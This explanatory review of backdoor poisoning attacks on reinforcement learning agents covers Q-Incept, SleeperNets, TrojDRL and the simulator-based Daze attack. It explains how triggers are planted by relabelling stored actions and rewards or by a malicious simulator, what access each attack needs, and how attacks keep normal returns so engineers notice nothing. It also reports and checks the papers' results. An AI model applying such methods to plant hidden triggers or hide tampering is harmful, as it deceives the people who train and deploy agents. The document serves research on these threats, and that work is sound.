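The attacker raised the reward on step 7 by 0.5, so it subtracted 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 from the reward on step 6. The return from step 6 is therefore unchanged, and the car's earlier choices look neither better nor worse. On step 7, turning right near a yellow sign now has a return of 10. If that is higher than the algorithm's estimate, the algorithm will make the car more likely to turn right the next time there is a yellow sign.

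The record still contains the times the car actually turned right with no sign in view and drove off the road. So the car learns to turn right when there is a sign and to stay on the road otherwise.

Most of the toy car's good steps already earn 1, the largest possible reward. On these steps, the attacker changes an image and an action but no rewards. Under SleeperNets, the same car's record contained rewards of −9 and 9.1.

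The attacker can't always subtract the full correction. If step 6 had earned only 0.2, subtracting 0.45 would give −0.25, and the attacker would have to record 0 instead. The return from step 6 would then be 0.25 too high, which would make the car's earlier choices look slightly better than they were.

### When the attacker starts

"Inception" refers to the false entries that the attacker puts into the agent's memory, not to the start of training. Q-Incept leaves the earliest experience unchanged because Q̂'s estimates are close to random until it has had some data to learn from. If the attacker relabelled steps before then, it would not know which were good.

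In the experiments, poisoning began after between 4% and 10% of training and then continued. On the Atari game Q*bert, the attacker waited for about 1 million of 15 million steps and updated Q̂ once every 50 steps. On Highway Merge, which had only 100,000 steps, the attacker waited for 10,000 and updated Q̂ every second step to learn as much as possible in the time available. A check of only the first few thousand steps would have found no poisoning in either case.

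The extra network also takes computing power. On a desktop with two high-end graphics cards, training on Q*bert ran at 730 steps per second under Q-Incept, compared with 1,038 under SleeperNets and 987 under TrojDRL. Rathbun and colleagues accept that a victim might notice the slowdown, but think training the attacker's network in parallel would greatly reduce it. They don't give the speed of a clean run, so it isn't clear how much the attack slows training overall.

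The timing of the edits also depends on the victim's algorithm. Against PPO, the attacker only needs to edit each episode once. But by the time DQN reuses an old step, both the agent and Q̂ may have changed, and a step that looked excellent early on may look poor. Rathbun and colleagues therefore edited DQN's steps after the algorithm had drawn them from the replay buffer. They note that an attacker could also keep a list of the poisoned steps and update them over time.

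### How far the theorems cover Q-Incept

Rathbun and colleagues argue that because deep reinforcement learning algorithms are designed to converge towards an optimal policy, training on the altered task will give the attacker both the backdoor and normal performance. Their argument does not guarantee this even for the altered task, because training often stops short of an optimal policy, as with SleeperNets. Q-Incept also departs from the altered task in several ways, some of which help the attacker.

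One difference is that step 5 of the procedure sets the reward on a triggered step to one of the limits, whether or not the previous reward has room for the correction. Rathbun and colleagues report that this gave higher attack success than using τ directly, with similar normal performance. It also avoids the tie in the two-action example, because the target action always gets the highest reward. But it removes the exact cancellation that the second theorem depends on.

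The choice of steps matters more. In the altered task, driving forward past the yellow sign still leads to a long, safe drive, and the target action is better only by the size of the bonus and penalty. Q-Incept relabels every above-average step it poisons as the target action, so other actions appear next to the trigger in the edited record only when the step was average or worse. The record therefore favors the target action much more strongly than the theory requires, and the agent may learn the backdoor more easily than the narrow margin of 100 to 99 suggests.

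The score can also mislead because the average in F covers different states as well as different actions, so a poor choice in an easy situation can score higher than the best choice in a difficult one. The attacker may therefore relabel steps that went well only because the situation was easy. The published procedure can also select a bad step on which the agent took the target action. It then raises the reward but leaves the bad outcome in place, which teaches the agent to avoid the action the attacker wants. Rathbun and colleagues say that bad steps are useful when the agent took some other action, but their procedure doesn't exclude bad steps on which it took the target action.

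Q-Incept also depends on good choices the agent has already made, and it can only use those it can identify with Q̂. In the altered task, by contrast, the best action follows automatically whenever the agent chooses the target action. Q-Incept did worst on Highway Merge, but it became much more reliable there when Rathbun and colleagues gave the attacker a fully trained Q-function. The quality of Q̂ therefore seems to limit the attack, at least when training is short.

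PPO is designed to learn from actions that the current policy chose in the states it saw. On a relabelled step, the agent chose a different action from the one recorded and never saw the trigger. The theorems describe an agent that meets triggered states while acting, so they don't show what PPO will do with relabelled steps. They help explain why Q-Incept might work, but experiments are needed to test whether it does.

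### Keeping triggered and normal states apart

Both theorems assume that no normal state looks like a triggered one. If yellow signs stand beside some of the training roads, the record will include real right turns next to them that ended in crashes. These would contradict the false entries, and the car's normal driving near such signs might get worse. The theorems also assume that each triggered state matches exactly one normal state. The attacker can easily meet this assumption in practice, because they have the original observation before adding the trigger.

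In the 2024 version of the paper, Rathbun and colleagues distinguished the two kinds of state on a simulated robot car by changing four readings from its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The altered readings showed objects directly in front of the car, behind it and on both sides. The task contained only one such object, so this pattern could never occur naturally. The 2025 version used the appended true-or-false value instead.

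A physical trigger is harder to choose. An ordinary object is easy to put in front of the sensor but may appear in normal training, while an object that never appears there may attract attention.

### Getting into the training memory

Q-Incept requires an attacker who can run programs on the victim's training machine and change values in its memory. The attacker reads the states, actions and rewards of each episode and modifies all three before the learning algorithm uses them. The attacker does not need access to the weights of the victim's network.

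Because the edits happen after the episode, nobody watching the simulator would see the agent do anything strange. To detect the attack, a victim would have to compare the stored actions with what followed them. This would be easy in the toy car example, where a right turn can't be followed by more road. Rathbun and colleagues expect mismatches to be much harder to find in a game or a computer network, where the same action can lead to many different results.

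Other researchers doubt that attackers will often have this much access. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) call such attacks highly impractical outside academic research, arguing that they require someone to break into a secure training system, work out how private code operates and write scripts that nobody notices. Their comparison of seven attacks lists Q-Incept as the only one that always requires knowledge of how the environment responds to actions and also requires changing states, actions and rewards. The first requirement looks wrong, because Q-Incept learns Q̂ from the agent's recorded experience and doesn't need a model of the environment. Q-Incept does need to change states, actions and rewards.

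*Fox in the Henhouse* similarly criticizes existing backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning for relying on what it describes as unrealistic access to the victim's parameters, rewards or observations. Its own attack uses a third-party policy that the victim trains alongside, and does not access the victim's memory. Rathbun and colleagues partly concede the point in their 2026 work on simulators, noting that Q-Incept has to read the agent's rewards to identify which actions turned out well.

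All three papers propose attacks that need less access, so each has a reason to emphasise how much access earlier attacks need. Vyas and colleagues also describe an easier way to gain access. Their attack, TrojanentRL, hides malicious code in the rollout buffer, the software component that stores an agent's experience until the next update. Many developers download this component as part of a public library and rarely read its code. Retraining a model from scratch with the same library reintroduces the backdoor. Attackers have already distributed malicious code this way. Vyas and colleagues cite torchtriton, a malicious package uploaded to the main public index of Python software.

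TrojanentRL alters rewards and observations, and Vyas and colleagues didn't try inception with it. But a rollout buffer holds the observations, actions and rewards at the moment Q-Incept needs to edit them. A tampered buffer could probably carry out inception against PPO without anyone breaking into the victim's machine, provided it could also train the Q-function without the victim noticing the extra computation.

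## Adversarial inception tested in seven training environments

Rathbun and colleagues (2025) compared Q-Incept with SleeperNets and TrojDRL on seven tasks, with all three attacks under the same reward limits. Q-Incept reached 100% success on five tasks, 93% on a network-defence task and 62% on a motorway merge. The older attacks came close to it only on Breakout.

### The tasks and the rules

Four of the tasks are Atari games. The other three are CAGE-2 (network defence), Highway Merge and Safety Car (the simulated robot car). All the agents trained with PPO.

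| Task | Target action | Training steps | Poisoning rate | Maximum poisoned steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | Move right | 15 million | 0.3% | 45,000 |
| Frogger | Move down | 10 million | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| Pacman | Do nothing | 40 million | 0.3% | 120,000 |
| Breakout | Do nothing | 15 million | 0.1% | 15,000 |
| CAGE-2 | Do nothing | 5 million | 1% | 50,000 |
| Highway Merge | Merge right | 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 |
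| Safety Car | Accelerate | 3 million | 0.1% | 3,000 |

Highway Merge has by far the highest poisoning rate, at 10%, but its agent trains so briefly that only Safety Car has fewer poisoned steps.

Rathbun and colleagues also ran every attack at a lower poisoning rate on each task. They chose both rates after seeing how the attacks behaved. Above the higher rate, at least one attack began to reduce the agent's return, and below the lower rate, success fell sharply for the attacks as a group. A real attacker with one chance to poison a training run would have to guess a suitable rate.

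The triggers were the checkerboard patch and the appended flag described earlier. None of these experiments involved a physical object in front of a sensor.

Each attacker could only use rewards between the lowest and highest that the task had produced so far. TrojDRL used a constant of 100, so it always gave the highest allowed reward for the target action and the lowest for any other. Within these limits, an attacker who changes only the reward on a triggered step can't favor the target action any more strongly.

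The settings suited SleeperNets less well, since it used c = 1 and the full value term (α = 1). Suppose the next state is worth 10 and γ = 0.9. The formula gives the target action a reward of 1 − 9 = −8 and any other action −1 − 9 = −10. If the task's rewards run from 0 to 1, both become 0, and the target action loses its bonus. With α = 0, the two rewards would have been 1 and 0. Rathbun and colleagues chose α = 1 because it changes the rewards the most, but a larger change isn't necessarily more useful once the limits apply. SleeperNets still beat TrojDRL on Q*bert and Safety Car, but its scores may understate what it could do within the limits.

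### Success rates

The table gives average success at the higher poisoning rate, with the standard deviation across five training runs that used different random seeds.

| Task | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 100% ± 0 | 55.6% ± 39.3 | 22.5% ± 20.7 |
| Frogger | 100% ± 0 | 0.0% ± 0 | 4.4% ± 9.9 |
| Pacman | 100% ± 0 | 11.3% ± 6.9 | 13.5% ± 4.5 |
| Breakout | 100% ± 0 | 100% ± 0 | 99.3% ± 0.4 |
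| CAGE-2 | 93.2% ± 15.1 | 0.1% ± 0.1 | 5.6% ± 7.7 |
| Highway Merge | 61.6% ± 23.3 | 1.5% ± 0.5 | 1.2% ± 0.7 |
| Safety Car | 100% ± 0 | 87.0% ± 29.1 | 54.0% ± 2.9 |

The older attacks depended heavily on oversized rewards, as results on the merge task show. In the 2024 experiments, SleeperNets reached 100% on this task at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and TrojDRL 57%. Under the reward limits, both stayed below 2% with 20 times as much poisoning.

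Some of the averages come from uneven runs. On CAGE-2, a mean of 93.2% with a standard deviation of 15.1 almost exactly matches four runs at 100% and one at 66%. SleeperNets' figures on Safety Car fit four runs at 100% and one at 35%, so Q-Incept's lead there seems to come from a single bad SleeperNets run. The lead looks more solid at the lower poisoning rate, where SleeperNets averaged 84% with a standard deviation of 13.5. One bad run among four perfect ones would have produced a much larger spread, so several runs must have scored below 100%.

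The table doesn't show how often an unpoisoned agent takes the target action when it sees the trigger, but the older attacks provide a rough substitute. Agents poisoned by SleeperNets almost never took the target action in Frogger (moving down) or CAGE-2 (doing nothing), so Q-Incept's success on these tasks is unlikely to reflect what the agent would have done anyway. The Breakout result is less informative about Q-Incept because every attack succeeded there.

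At the lower poisoning rates, Q-Incept still reached 100% on Q*bert, Breakout and Safety Car. It fell to 89.5% on Frogger, 60% on Pacman, 53% on Highway Merge and 31% on CAGE-2. On Pacman, its standard deviation was 46 points, so it worked almost perfectly in some runs and hardly at all in others. TrojDRL averaged 49% and SleeperNets 43% on Pacman at the same rate, also with wide spreads, so Q-Incept had no clear advantage there.

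The older attacks sometimes succeeded less often with more poisoning. When the poisoning rate on Frogger rose from 0.1% to 0.3%, SleeperNets fell from 46% to 0% and TrojDRL from 44% to 4%. Both also dropped on Pacman. Rathbun and colleagues report this pattern without explaining it. One possible reason is that rewards within the limits can't make up for the harm the target action does, and more triggered examples teach the agent this more thoroughly. At the lower rate, the agent may have barely learned to treat triggered states differently, in which case some of the 44% to 46% would be its normal tendency to move down. With Q-Incept's relabelled records, by contrast, each extra example usually adds evidence in favour of the target action.

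### Performance without the trigger

The next table compares benign returns at the higher poisoning rate with those of agents trained without poisoning. Higher returns are better in every environment, including CAGE-2, where the returns are negative.

| Task | No poisoning | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 17,322 ± 1,773 | 18,381 ± 882 | 16,840 ± 1,982 | 17,617 ± 909 |
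| Frogger | 380 ± 89 | 392 ± 37 | 367 ± 51 | 366 ± 34 |
| Pacman | 629 ± 237 | 583 ± 116 | 666 ± 282 | 671 ± 189 |
| Breakout | 477 ± 9 | 461 ± 20 | 443 ± 14 | 455 ± 17 |
| CAGE-2 | −45.2 ± 15.7 | −45.5 ± 8.0 | −50.2 ± 8.5 | −53.1 ± 8.7 |
| Highway Merge | 15.17 ± 0.01 | 14.85 ± 0.15 | 15.14 ± 0.01 | 15.11 ± 0.03 |
| Safety Car | 12.03 ± 0.16 | 12.00 ± 0.16 | 9.23 ± 1.98 | 10.86 ± 1.13 |

Q-Incept's returns are close to normal on every task. On Q*bert and Frogger they are slightly above the unpoisoned average, but the differences are well within the spread between runs, so they don't suggest that poisoning helps.

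The clearest drop in return under Q-Incept was on Highway Merge, at about 2%. The unpoisoned runs there were nearly identical, so the drop probably isn't chance. SleeperNets and TrojDRL had better returns on this task, but neither planted a working backdoor. The largest drop was on Pacman at the lower poisoning rate, where agents under Q-Incept averaged 457, 27% below the unpoisoned average. Unpoisoned Pacman agents varied so much that five runs can't show whether the attack caused the drop.

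This variation helps the attacker. An engineer who trains one CAGE-2 agent and gets a return of −55 has no reason to suspect an attack, since unpoisoned agents often score that low. They might notice a merge agent scoring 14.85 instead of 15.17, but only after training several unpoisoned agents for comparison.

### What makes the attack work

Q-Incept also chooses its steps and sets its rewards differently from the older attacks, so the comparison alone doesn't show how much the relabelling matters. To test this, Rathbun and colleagues ran a version called Q-Vanilla, which chooses steps and changes rewards in the same way but leaves the recorded actions unchanged. On CAGE-2, with a poisoning rate of 1%, Q-Vanilla's success rate stayed below 5%, compared with 93% for Q-Incept.

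This is good evidence that relabelling is essential on CAGE-2. It doesn't show that relabelling alone would be enough, because the experiment never combined it with randomly chosen steps. The effect would probably be smaller on an easier task. TrojDRL reached 99% on Breakout without changing recorded actions, so Q-Vanilla might do well there too.

In a second test, Rathbun and colleagues checked whether Q̂ had too little time to become accurate on Highway Merge. They gave the attacker a Q-function that they had already trained on the merge until it stopped improving. With this version, called Oracle-Incept, average success rose from 62% to 93%.

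Oracle-Incept requires more of the attacker than Q-Incept does, because the attacker needs a copy of the victim's task to train on beforehand. A copy could be hard to get for a private system, but if the task is built on a public simulator, an attacker might be able to train the Q-function before the attack.

### How little poisoning is enough

Rathbun and colleagues tried five poisoning rates on Q*bert:

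| Poisoning rate | Maximum poisoned steps | Success | Benign return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 45,000 | 100% | 18,381 |
| 0.1% | 15,000 | 100% | 17,749 |
| 0.05% | 7,500 | 100% | 17,937 |
| 0.03% | 4,500 | 98.3% | 16,573 |
| 0.01% | 1,500 | 21.1% | 16,374 |

On Q*bert, the attack works almost perfectly with 4,500 poisoned steps and mostly fails with 1,500. SleeperNets had about the same success at a 0.03% poisoning rate in the 2024 experiments, which did not limit the rewards it could use. So staying within the reward limits doesn't seem to force the attacker to poison more steps in this game.

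The attack needs much more poisoning in CAGE-2. Its success rate was about 31% when 0.5% of training steps were poisoned, 93% at 1%, 100% at 1.5% and 98.6% at 2%. The main comparison used the 1% rate, so its 93% is not the attack's maximum. The agent's return stayed between about −44 and −51 at all four rates. Neither of the older attacks exceeded 6% success at any of these rates, and the agent's return under TrojDRL fell to −64 at 2%.

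Q-Incept also works against DQN, though Rathbun and colleagues call these results preliminary. On Q*bert, its attack success rate was 92.6% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and 88.5% at 1%, averaged over five runs each. The small fall at the higher poisoning rate could be noise. Both success rates are lower than the 98.3% Q-Incept achieved against PPO at a poisoning rate of 0.03%. The poisoned DQN agents' returns were 14,092 and 13,574, close to the clean agent's 13,724. Rathbun and colleagues think the attack may need a different way of scoring steps to be most effective against DQN.

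Q-Incept achieves these results but slows training. At the speeds given earlier, a full Q*bert run would take about 5.7 hours under Q-Incept and 4.0 hours under SleeperNets. The slowdown could be proportionally larger on Highway Merge, where the attacker updated Q̂ far more often, although the run is so short that the extra time might go unnoticed.

### Why some tasks resist

Rathbun and colleagues think the main difference between easy and hard tasks is how much a single action matters. As in Breakout, one mistaken action in Safety Car probably changes little, because the robot car accelerates weakly. In Frogger, moving down at the wrong moment can end the game at once.

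This explains the older attacks' results well, because their records keep the real consequences of the target action. It should matter much less for Q-Incept, which pairs the target action with the results of a better action. Q-Incept's 100% on Frogger fits this explanation.

They offer three reasons for the poor results on Highway Merge:

- All its rewards are positive, so the attacker can't give the agent a negative reward for ignoring the trigger.
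- Agents learn the task very quickly.
- An episode ends as soon as the car crashes, so merging into another car costs the agent all its later rewards.

The last of these can't fully explain Q-Incept's difficulty, for the same reason as in Frogger. The agent also has plenty of untriggered experience in which merging right ended badly, and its network has to learn that merging right is the better choice when the checkerboard is present. That may take more examples than a short training run provides.

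Speed of learning looks like the most important reason, because Oracle-Incept succeeded with the same rewards and the same crashes, and only the quality of the Q-function changed. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that a task's design could itself limit backdoors. The merge gives only weak support for this, since most of its resistance disappeared when the attacker had a better Q-function.

They are less sure about CAGE-2. Doing nothing is a poor choice in every state, and the agent has many other actions to choose from. Either fact could make the backdoor harder to learn, but they didn't test the two separately. The higher poisoning rates show that CAGE-2 mainly requires more data.

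### Independent tests

Rathbun and colleagues presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025 and released their code. No independent group appears to have repeated the seven-task comparison since, though the original researchers used Q-Incept again as a baseline in their 2026 simulator work.

The closest thing to an outside test is *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), in which Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues adapted four backdoor attacks to a DQN agent that helps control a mobile radio network. The agent reads measurements such as data rates and signal strength and chooses between a normal action and one that degrades the service. Under their version of Q-Incept, the undefended agent chose the harmful action on 100% of triggered steps.

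That version is much simpler than the original. The attacker adds invented records to the replay buffer, each pairing a triggered state with the harmful action and a reward that includes a bonus. Uddin and colleagues don't describe a search for good steps or a separate Q-network. Their versions of TrojDRL and SleeperNets also reached 100%, so the task is too easy to show whether inception has any advantage. The agent had only two actions and learned from recorded measurements instead of a live network. The result shows that false records can plant a backdoor in another kind of system, but it doesn't confirm the figures for the seven original tasks.

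*BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also tests defences against the reward-limited attack. It reports how much of the agent's lost performance each defence restored, but not how often the attack succeeded.

*Fox in the Henhouse* and Vyas and colleagues criticize the access such attacks need, not the measured success rates. Those rates still come from only the group that designed the attack, with five runs per setting. Five runs are enough to establish the large gaps on Frogger and CAGE-2 but not the smaller ones on Safety Car.

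## Backdoors planted by a simulator: the Daze attack and its test on robots

Q-Incept requires an attacker who can change values in the memory of the victim's training machine. In their 2026 paper on simulators, Rathbun and colleagues describe an attacker without access to that machine, who develops a robotics simulator, publishes it, and waits for people to train agents in it.

The developer controls what the simulator does with each action and what observation it sends back, but can't see or change the rewards. The developer also doesn't know what task the user has chosen. The same backdoor has to work whether the user is teaching a robot to carry plates or to cross a junction.

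Earlier attacks fail under these conditions because TrojDRL and SleeperNets need to write false rewards, and Q-Incept needs to read the real ones to find steps that went well. As an inner-loop attacker, the developer also can't wait to see how an episode ends. Rathbun and colleagues' attack, Daze, relies on the developer being able to safely assume that acting at random goes badly in almost any task.

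### One trigger, step by step

A simulator with Daze built in works like this:

1. It responds honestly most of the time. After each normal step there is a small probability, β, that it adds the trigger to the next observation.
2. The agent chooses an action, and the simulator measures how far this is from the target action. In a game with a few separate actions, the error is 0 for the target action and 1 for any other. For continuous actions, the error is the largest gap between any part of the chosen action and the same part of the target.
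3. If the error is below a small threshold, the simulator doesn't carry out the action. It returns the same observation without the trigger, and the agent chooses again.
4. If the error is larger, the simulator discards the agent's choice and carries out a random action. It goes on doing this for a number of steps equal to the error times a constant, the daze factor, rounded up. It marks the observations during these steps, for example with added noise, and then gives control back to the agent.

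Suppose a two-wheeled robot's target action is full speed on both wheels (1 and 1). The robot sees the trigger and chooses 0.9 for the left wheel and 0.5 for the right. The largest gap between a chosen speed and its target is 0.5, so with a daze factor of 8 the robot takes 8 × 0.5 = 4 random steps. The first replaces the action it has just chosen, and the other three replace its next three choices. Full reverse (−1) on either wheel would make the gap 2 and cause 16 random steps.

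In the toy car example, the target action is turning right at a yellow sign. If the car turns right, the simulator leaves it where it is and removes the sign. The user's code gives the usual reward of 1 because the car is still on the road, and the car then drives on, so its return is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. If the car drives forward instead, the simulator chooses between forward and right at random eight times. The car then has a 1 in 256 chance of staying on the road throughout, and its return drops to about 0.92. The gap between the two actions is therefore about 9, compared with only 1 under Inception in the earlier example.

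As with inception, the agent never sees the real consequences of the target action at a trigger, because the simulator never carries out the action there. The random steps are marked so that the agent can learn that its choices make no difference while the mark is present. Normal observations never carry the mark, so the agent need not conclude the same about ordinary driving.

Daze is further from an ordinary data-poisoning trojan than inception is. In BadNets and inception, the attacker writes a false entry next to a triggered input. Under Daze, the stored record correctly gives the observation the agent received, the action it chose and the reward that the user's code computed, but the simulated world's response to the action is false. Someone who read the record closely could still notice that a car had turned right and stayed on the road. Rathbun and colleagues think a developer could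 pass such disturbances off as the random variation that many simulators add to make policies more robust.

### The guarantee and its assumption

Rathbun and colleagues prove two theorems about a task altered in this way:

- A policy that is optimal in the altered task always takes the target action when the trigger is present.
- The same policy is also optimal in the original task.

The first result is stronger than its counterpart for inception, which allowed ties between the target action and others.

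The proof uses an imaginary version of the task in which the trigger and the marks still appear but the agent always keeps control. The best return in this version is the same as in the original task. Taking control away from the agent can't raise that return, so it is also an upper limit for the altered task. An agent that takes the target action at every trigger, and otherwise acts as well as possible, reaches this limit because it never loses control. An agent that sometimes ignores the trigger falls short because it spends some steps acting at random, which by assumption no optimal policy does. The second theorem follows because the optimal agent is never dazed, so it faces essentially the original task.

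The assumption is that choosing at random is not optimal in any state. Many tasks violate it in some states. For example, if two routes are equally short, an agent can choose between them at random without doing worse. Rathbun and colleagues argue that this seldom matters, because an agent that is still acting at random a few steps later will probably reach a state where bad choices reduce its reward.

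The formula for the assumption is stricter than the description in the text. The formula requires some other policy to be strictly better in every state, but if a policy acts at random at the start of a task and perfectly from then on, no other policy can be strictly better in the later states. The proof only needs the weaker version in the description, so this doesn't undermine the theorems.

The working attack differs from the theory in how it treats an agent that takes the target action. In theory, the world then responds as if the agent had done whatever it would have done without the trigger. The developer can't read the agent's policy, so the simulator instead removes the trigger and waits for the agent to choose again, which wastes a step. A robot rewarded for progress receives no reward while it stands still, and with γ = 0.99 the delay reduces the value of its future rewards by 1%.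 Taking the target action therefore slightly reduces the agent's return, though usually far less than several random steps would. As with the earlier attacks, the theorems describe optimal policies, which real training may not reach.

### Results on simulated bodies

The first tests used three standard MuJoCo tasks. Half Cheetah is a two-legged runner, Hopper is a single leg that must hop forward, and Reacher is an arm that must touch a target. The target action was −1 for every joint, which makes the robots fall over or stop moving. The trigger was a flag appended to the observation. Each PPO agent trained for 2 million steps at a poisoning rate of 1%, or about 20,000 triggered steps. An action counted as a success if its error was no more than 0.2.

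| | Half Cheetah | Hopper | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success: Daze | 92.4% | 94.1% | 98.5% |
| Success: TrojDRL | 20.3% | 25.6% | 65.5% |
| Success: SleeperNets | 3.3% | 7.5% | 0.0% |
| Return: no poisoning | 1,736 ± 95 | 2,085 ± 287 | −5.4 ± 1.5 |
| Return: Daze | 1,628 ± 100 | 2,322 ± 345 | −5.1 ± 0.7 |
| Return: TrojDRL | 604 ± 322 | 985 ± 99 | −15.8 ± 1.5 |
| Return: SleeperNets | 1,511 ± 92 | 1,932 ± 535 | −5.3 ± 0.5 |

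Agents backdoored by Daze earn close to normal returns when the trigger is absent. The 6% shortfall on Half Cheetah is about one standard deviation, and each average comes from five training runs.

The table is much better evidence that Daze works than that reward poisoning fails, because Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt TrojDRL and SleeperNets to continuous actions themselves. They made the false reward depend on the distance from the target action, and they suggest that a better adaptation might perform better. They left out Q-Incept because it has to pick the best action from a list, and continuous actions can't be listed.

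Daze was even more successful against TD3, a continuous-action algorithm that reuses stored steps, as DQN does, with success rates between 99.5% and 100% on all three tasks. Rathbun and colleagues think this is because TD3 estimates an action's value partly from its estimate of the next state's value. Once it has learned that dazed states have low value, it immediately lowers its estimate for any action that leads to one, while PPO relies on noisier returns. Benign returns were normal on Half Cheetah and Reacher. The Hopper comparison is unusable because the paper lists the same clean return and standard deviation for TD3 as for PPO, which is probably a copying error.

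### The daze factor and the extra steps

Rathbun and colleagues varied the daze factor and the poisoning rate on Hopper. The table gives the success rate for each combination.

| Daze factor | Random steps for an error of 0.5 | 0.25% poisoning | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 29.7% | 26.5% | 40.3% | 25.2% |
| 4 | 2 | 79.7% | 89.3% | 69.9% | 55.0% |
| 8 | 4 | 86.9% | 94.1% | 92.4% | 85.8% |
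| 16 | 8 | 95.2% | 98.1% | 95.6% | 85.8% |

The daze factor matters far more than the poisoning rate. With a factor of 1, a wrong action leads to one or two random steps, and an error of 0.3 leads to as many as an error of 0.9. This gives the agent little incentive to move towards the target action and little feedback when it gets closer. A factor of 16 makes the penalty larger and more finely graded, and the attack then succeeds 95% of the time with only about 5,000 triggered steps.

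Raising the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 2% reduced success at every daze factor. Rathbun and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. At a 2% rate, the trigger appears about once every 50 normal steps, so an untrained agent with an error of 1 and a daze factor of 16 would spend about a quarter of its time moving at random, leaving it less chance to learn. This combination of poisoning rate and daze factor was also the only one that clearly reduced the benign return, to 1,408. In all the others, the average benign return was no more than one standard deviation below a clean agent's.

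The entry for a 1% rate and a factor of 8 differs slightly from the 94.1% in the main results for the same settings, but the difference is within the spread between runs.

The poisoning rate counts only the steps with the trigger, so it understates how much of the training Daze disturbs. The random steps added 2.0% on Half Cheetah, 0.3% on Hopper and 0.19% on Reacher. On Half Cheetah, Daze therefore disturbed about 60,000 steps, not just the 20,000 with the trigger. The ranking of the three robots makes sense because Half Cheetah has six joints, Hopper three and Reacher two, and with more joints it takes longer to pick an action at random that is close to the target in all of them. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that Daze had a higher effective poisoning rate than rival attacks. They say that poisoning more steps in the rival attacks didn't make them more successful and often lowered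 returns.

### Atari games, and a problem with the comparison

On four Atari games, Daze succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time with the checkerboard trigger and a poisoning rate of 0.3%.

| Game | Daze | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 99.3% | 100% | 100% | 88.2% |
| Frogger | 99.9% | 99.2% | 100% | 95.7% |
| Pacman | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% |
| Breakout | 97.6% | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |

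The older attacks probably faced no reward limits in the Daze experiments, because SleeperNets scored 100% on Frogger there but 0% at the same poisoning rate in the 2025 experiments, which enforced such limits. Daze therefore roughly matches attackers who can set any reward, without changing any rewards.

In these games, every wrong action leads to eight random steps. Those steps added 0.12% to 0.23% to the poisoning rate. This implies that the agents failed to take the target action at only about 5% to 10% of triggers over all of training, so they must have learned the backdoor early.

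Rathbun and colleagues also report that Daze had a much higher average benign return than all the earlier attacks, but the comparison with Q-Incept uses the wrong numbers. The 2026 paper lists a poisoning rate of 0.3% for every attack and game, yet its four Q-Incept returns and their standard deviations are identical to those Rathbun and colleagues published in 2025 for lower rates.

| Game | No poisoning | Daze (2026) | Q-Incept as printed in 2026 | Q-Incept in 2025, lower rate | Q-Incept in 2025, higher rate |
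|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 17,322 | 18,052 | 17,749 | 17,749 (0.1%) | 18,381 (0.3%) |
| Frogger | 380.4 | 479.8 | 437.9 | 437.9 (0.1%) | 392.3 (0.3%) |
| Pacman | 628.7 | 591.8 | 457.1 | 457.1 (0.1%) | 583.0 (0.3%) |
| Breakout | 476.5 | 465.6 | 456.1 | 456.1 (0.05%) | 460.8 (0.1%) |

When the comparison uses the 2025 returns for the higher rate, Q-Incept beats Daze on Q*bert and nearly matches it on Pacman and Breakout. Daze keeps a clear lead only on Frogger, where its returns varied by 88 points between runs.

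The 2026 table seems to pair Q-Incept's success rates at one poisoning rate with its returns at another. At the lower poisoning rate, the 2025 paper reported success rates of 60.1% on Pacman and 89.5% on Frogger, but the 2026 table lists 100% and 99.2%. The table contains at least one other error. It gives a standard deviation of 3.1 points for Daze's 99.9% success rate on Frogger, but five success rates that average 99.9% can't vary that much. None of this affects the main finding that Daze plants a working backdoor.

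Daze was least successful on Breakout, the game where the reward-based attacks did best. Against DQN at the 0.3% poisoning rate, it reached 96.5% on Q*bert but only 74.1% on Breakout. Raising the rate to 1% increased the Breakout figure to 90.1%. A likely reason is that single actions matter little in Breakout, which helped the earlier attacks. But Daze depends on random actions harming the agent, and eight of them may do no harm while the ball is at the other end of the screen.

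### Two robots and a foam plus sign

Rathbun and colleagues then trained agents for two tasks that they could set up in a real room. Both robots used depth cameras, which record distance but not colour.

In the Intersection task, a small wheeled robot, a Turtlebot2, has to cross a junction without hitting another Turtlebot that arrives from the side. The other robot stops at the junction for a random time and then either goes straight on or turns, with equal probability. The agent earns rewards for progress and 200 for reaching the far side. It loses 5 for each step it spends in the junction before the other robot has crossed, and 100 for a collision. The target action is to drive forward at full speed.

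In the Waiter task, a larger robot made by Fetch Robotics has to carry a red ball balanced on a plate to a table three metres away. The target action was to drive forward while spinning left as fast as possible.

The trigger was a foam plus sign hung from the ceiling in front of the robot. The agents learned to respond to it in rooms simulated in PyBullet to match the real ones, with flat walls around the edge to hide background objects. During training, the simulator slightly varied the plus sign's position, size and pixel values so that the backdoor wouldn't depend on one exact image.

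| | Intersection | Waiter |
|---|---|---|
| Success: Daze | 92.3% ± 6.4 | 93.2% ± 6.2 |
| Success: SleeperNets | 99.8% ± 0.1 | 74.5% ± 49.4 |
| Success: TrojDRL | 65.5% ± 21.9 | 5.4% ± 6.2 |
| Return: no poisoning | 238.4 ± 2.1 | 441.3 ± 19.1 |
| Return: Daze | 226.7 ± 14.2 | 392.7 ± 89.1 |
| Return: SleeperNets | 158.6 ± 137.7 | 404.3 ± 57.4 |
| Return: TrojDRL | 223.8 ± 13.9 | 375.4 ± 130.5 |

All these figures come from simulation, including the 92.3% and 93.2% for Daze, even though the paper's table lists those two under the heading "Real World Environments".

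SleeperNets beat Daze on Intersection, but with a lower return that Rathbun and colleagues say would make it easy to detect. However, its average and spread match what four runs near 220 and one near −88 would produce. A victim would have noticed the bad run but might well have missed the other four. Daze disturbed more steps on Intersection and Waiter than on most other tasks, with random steps adding 2.3% and 1.7% respectively.

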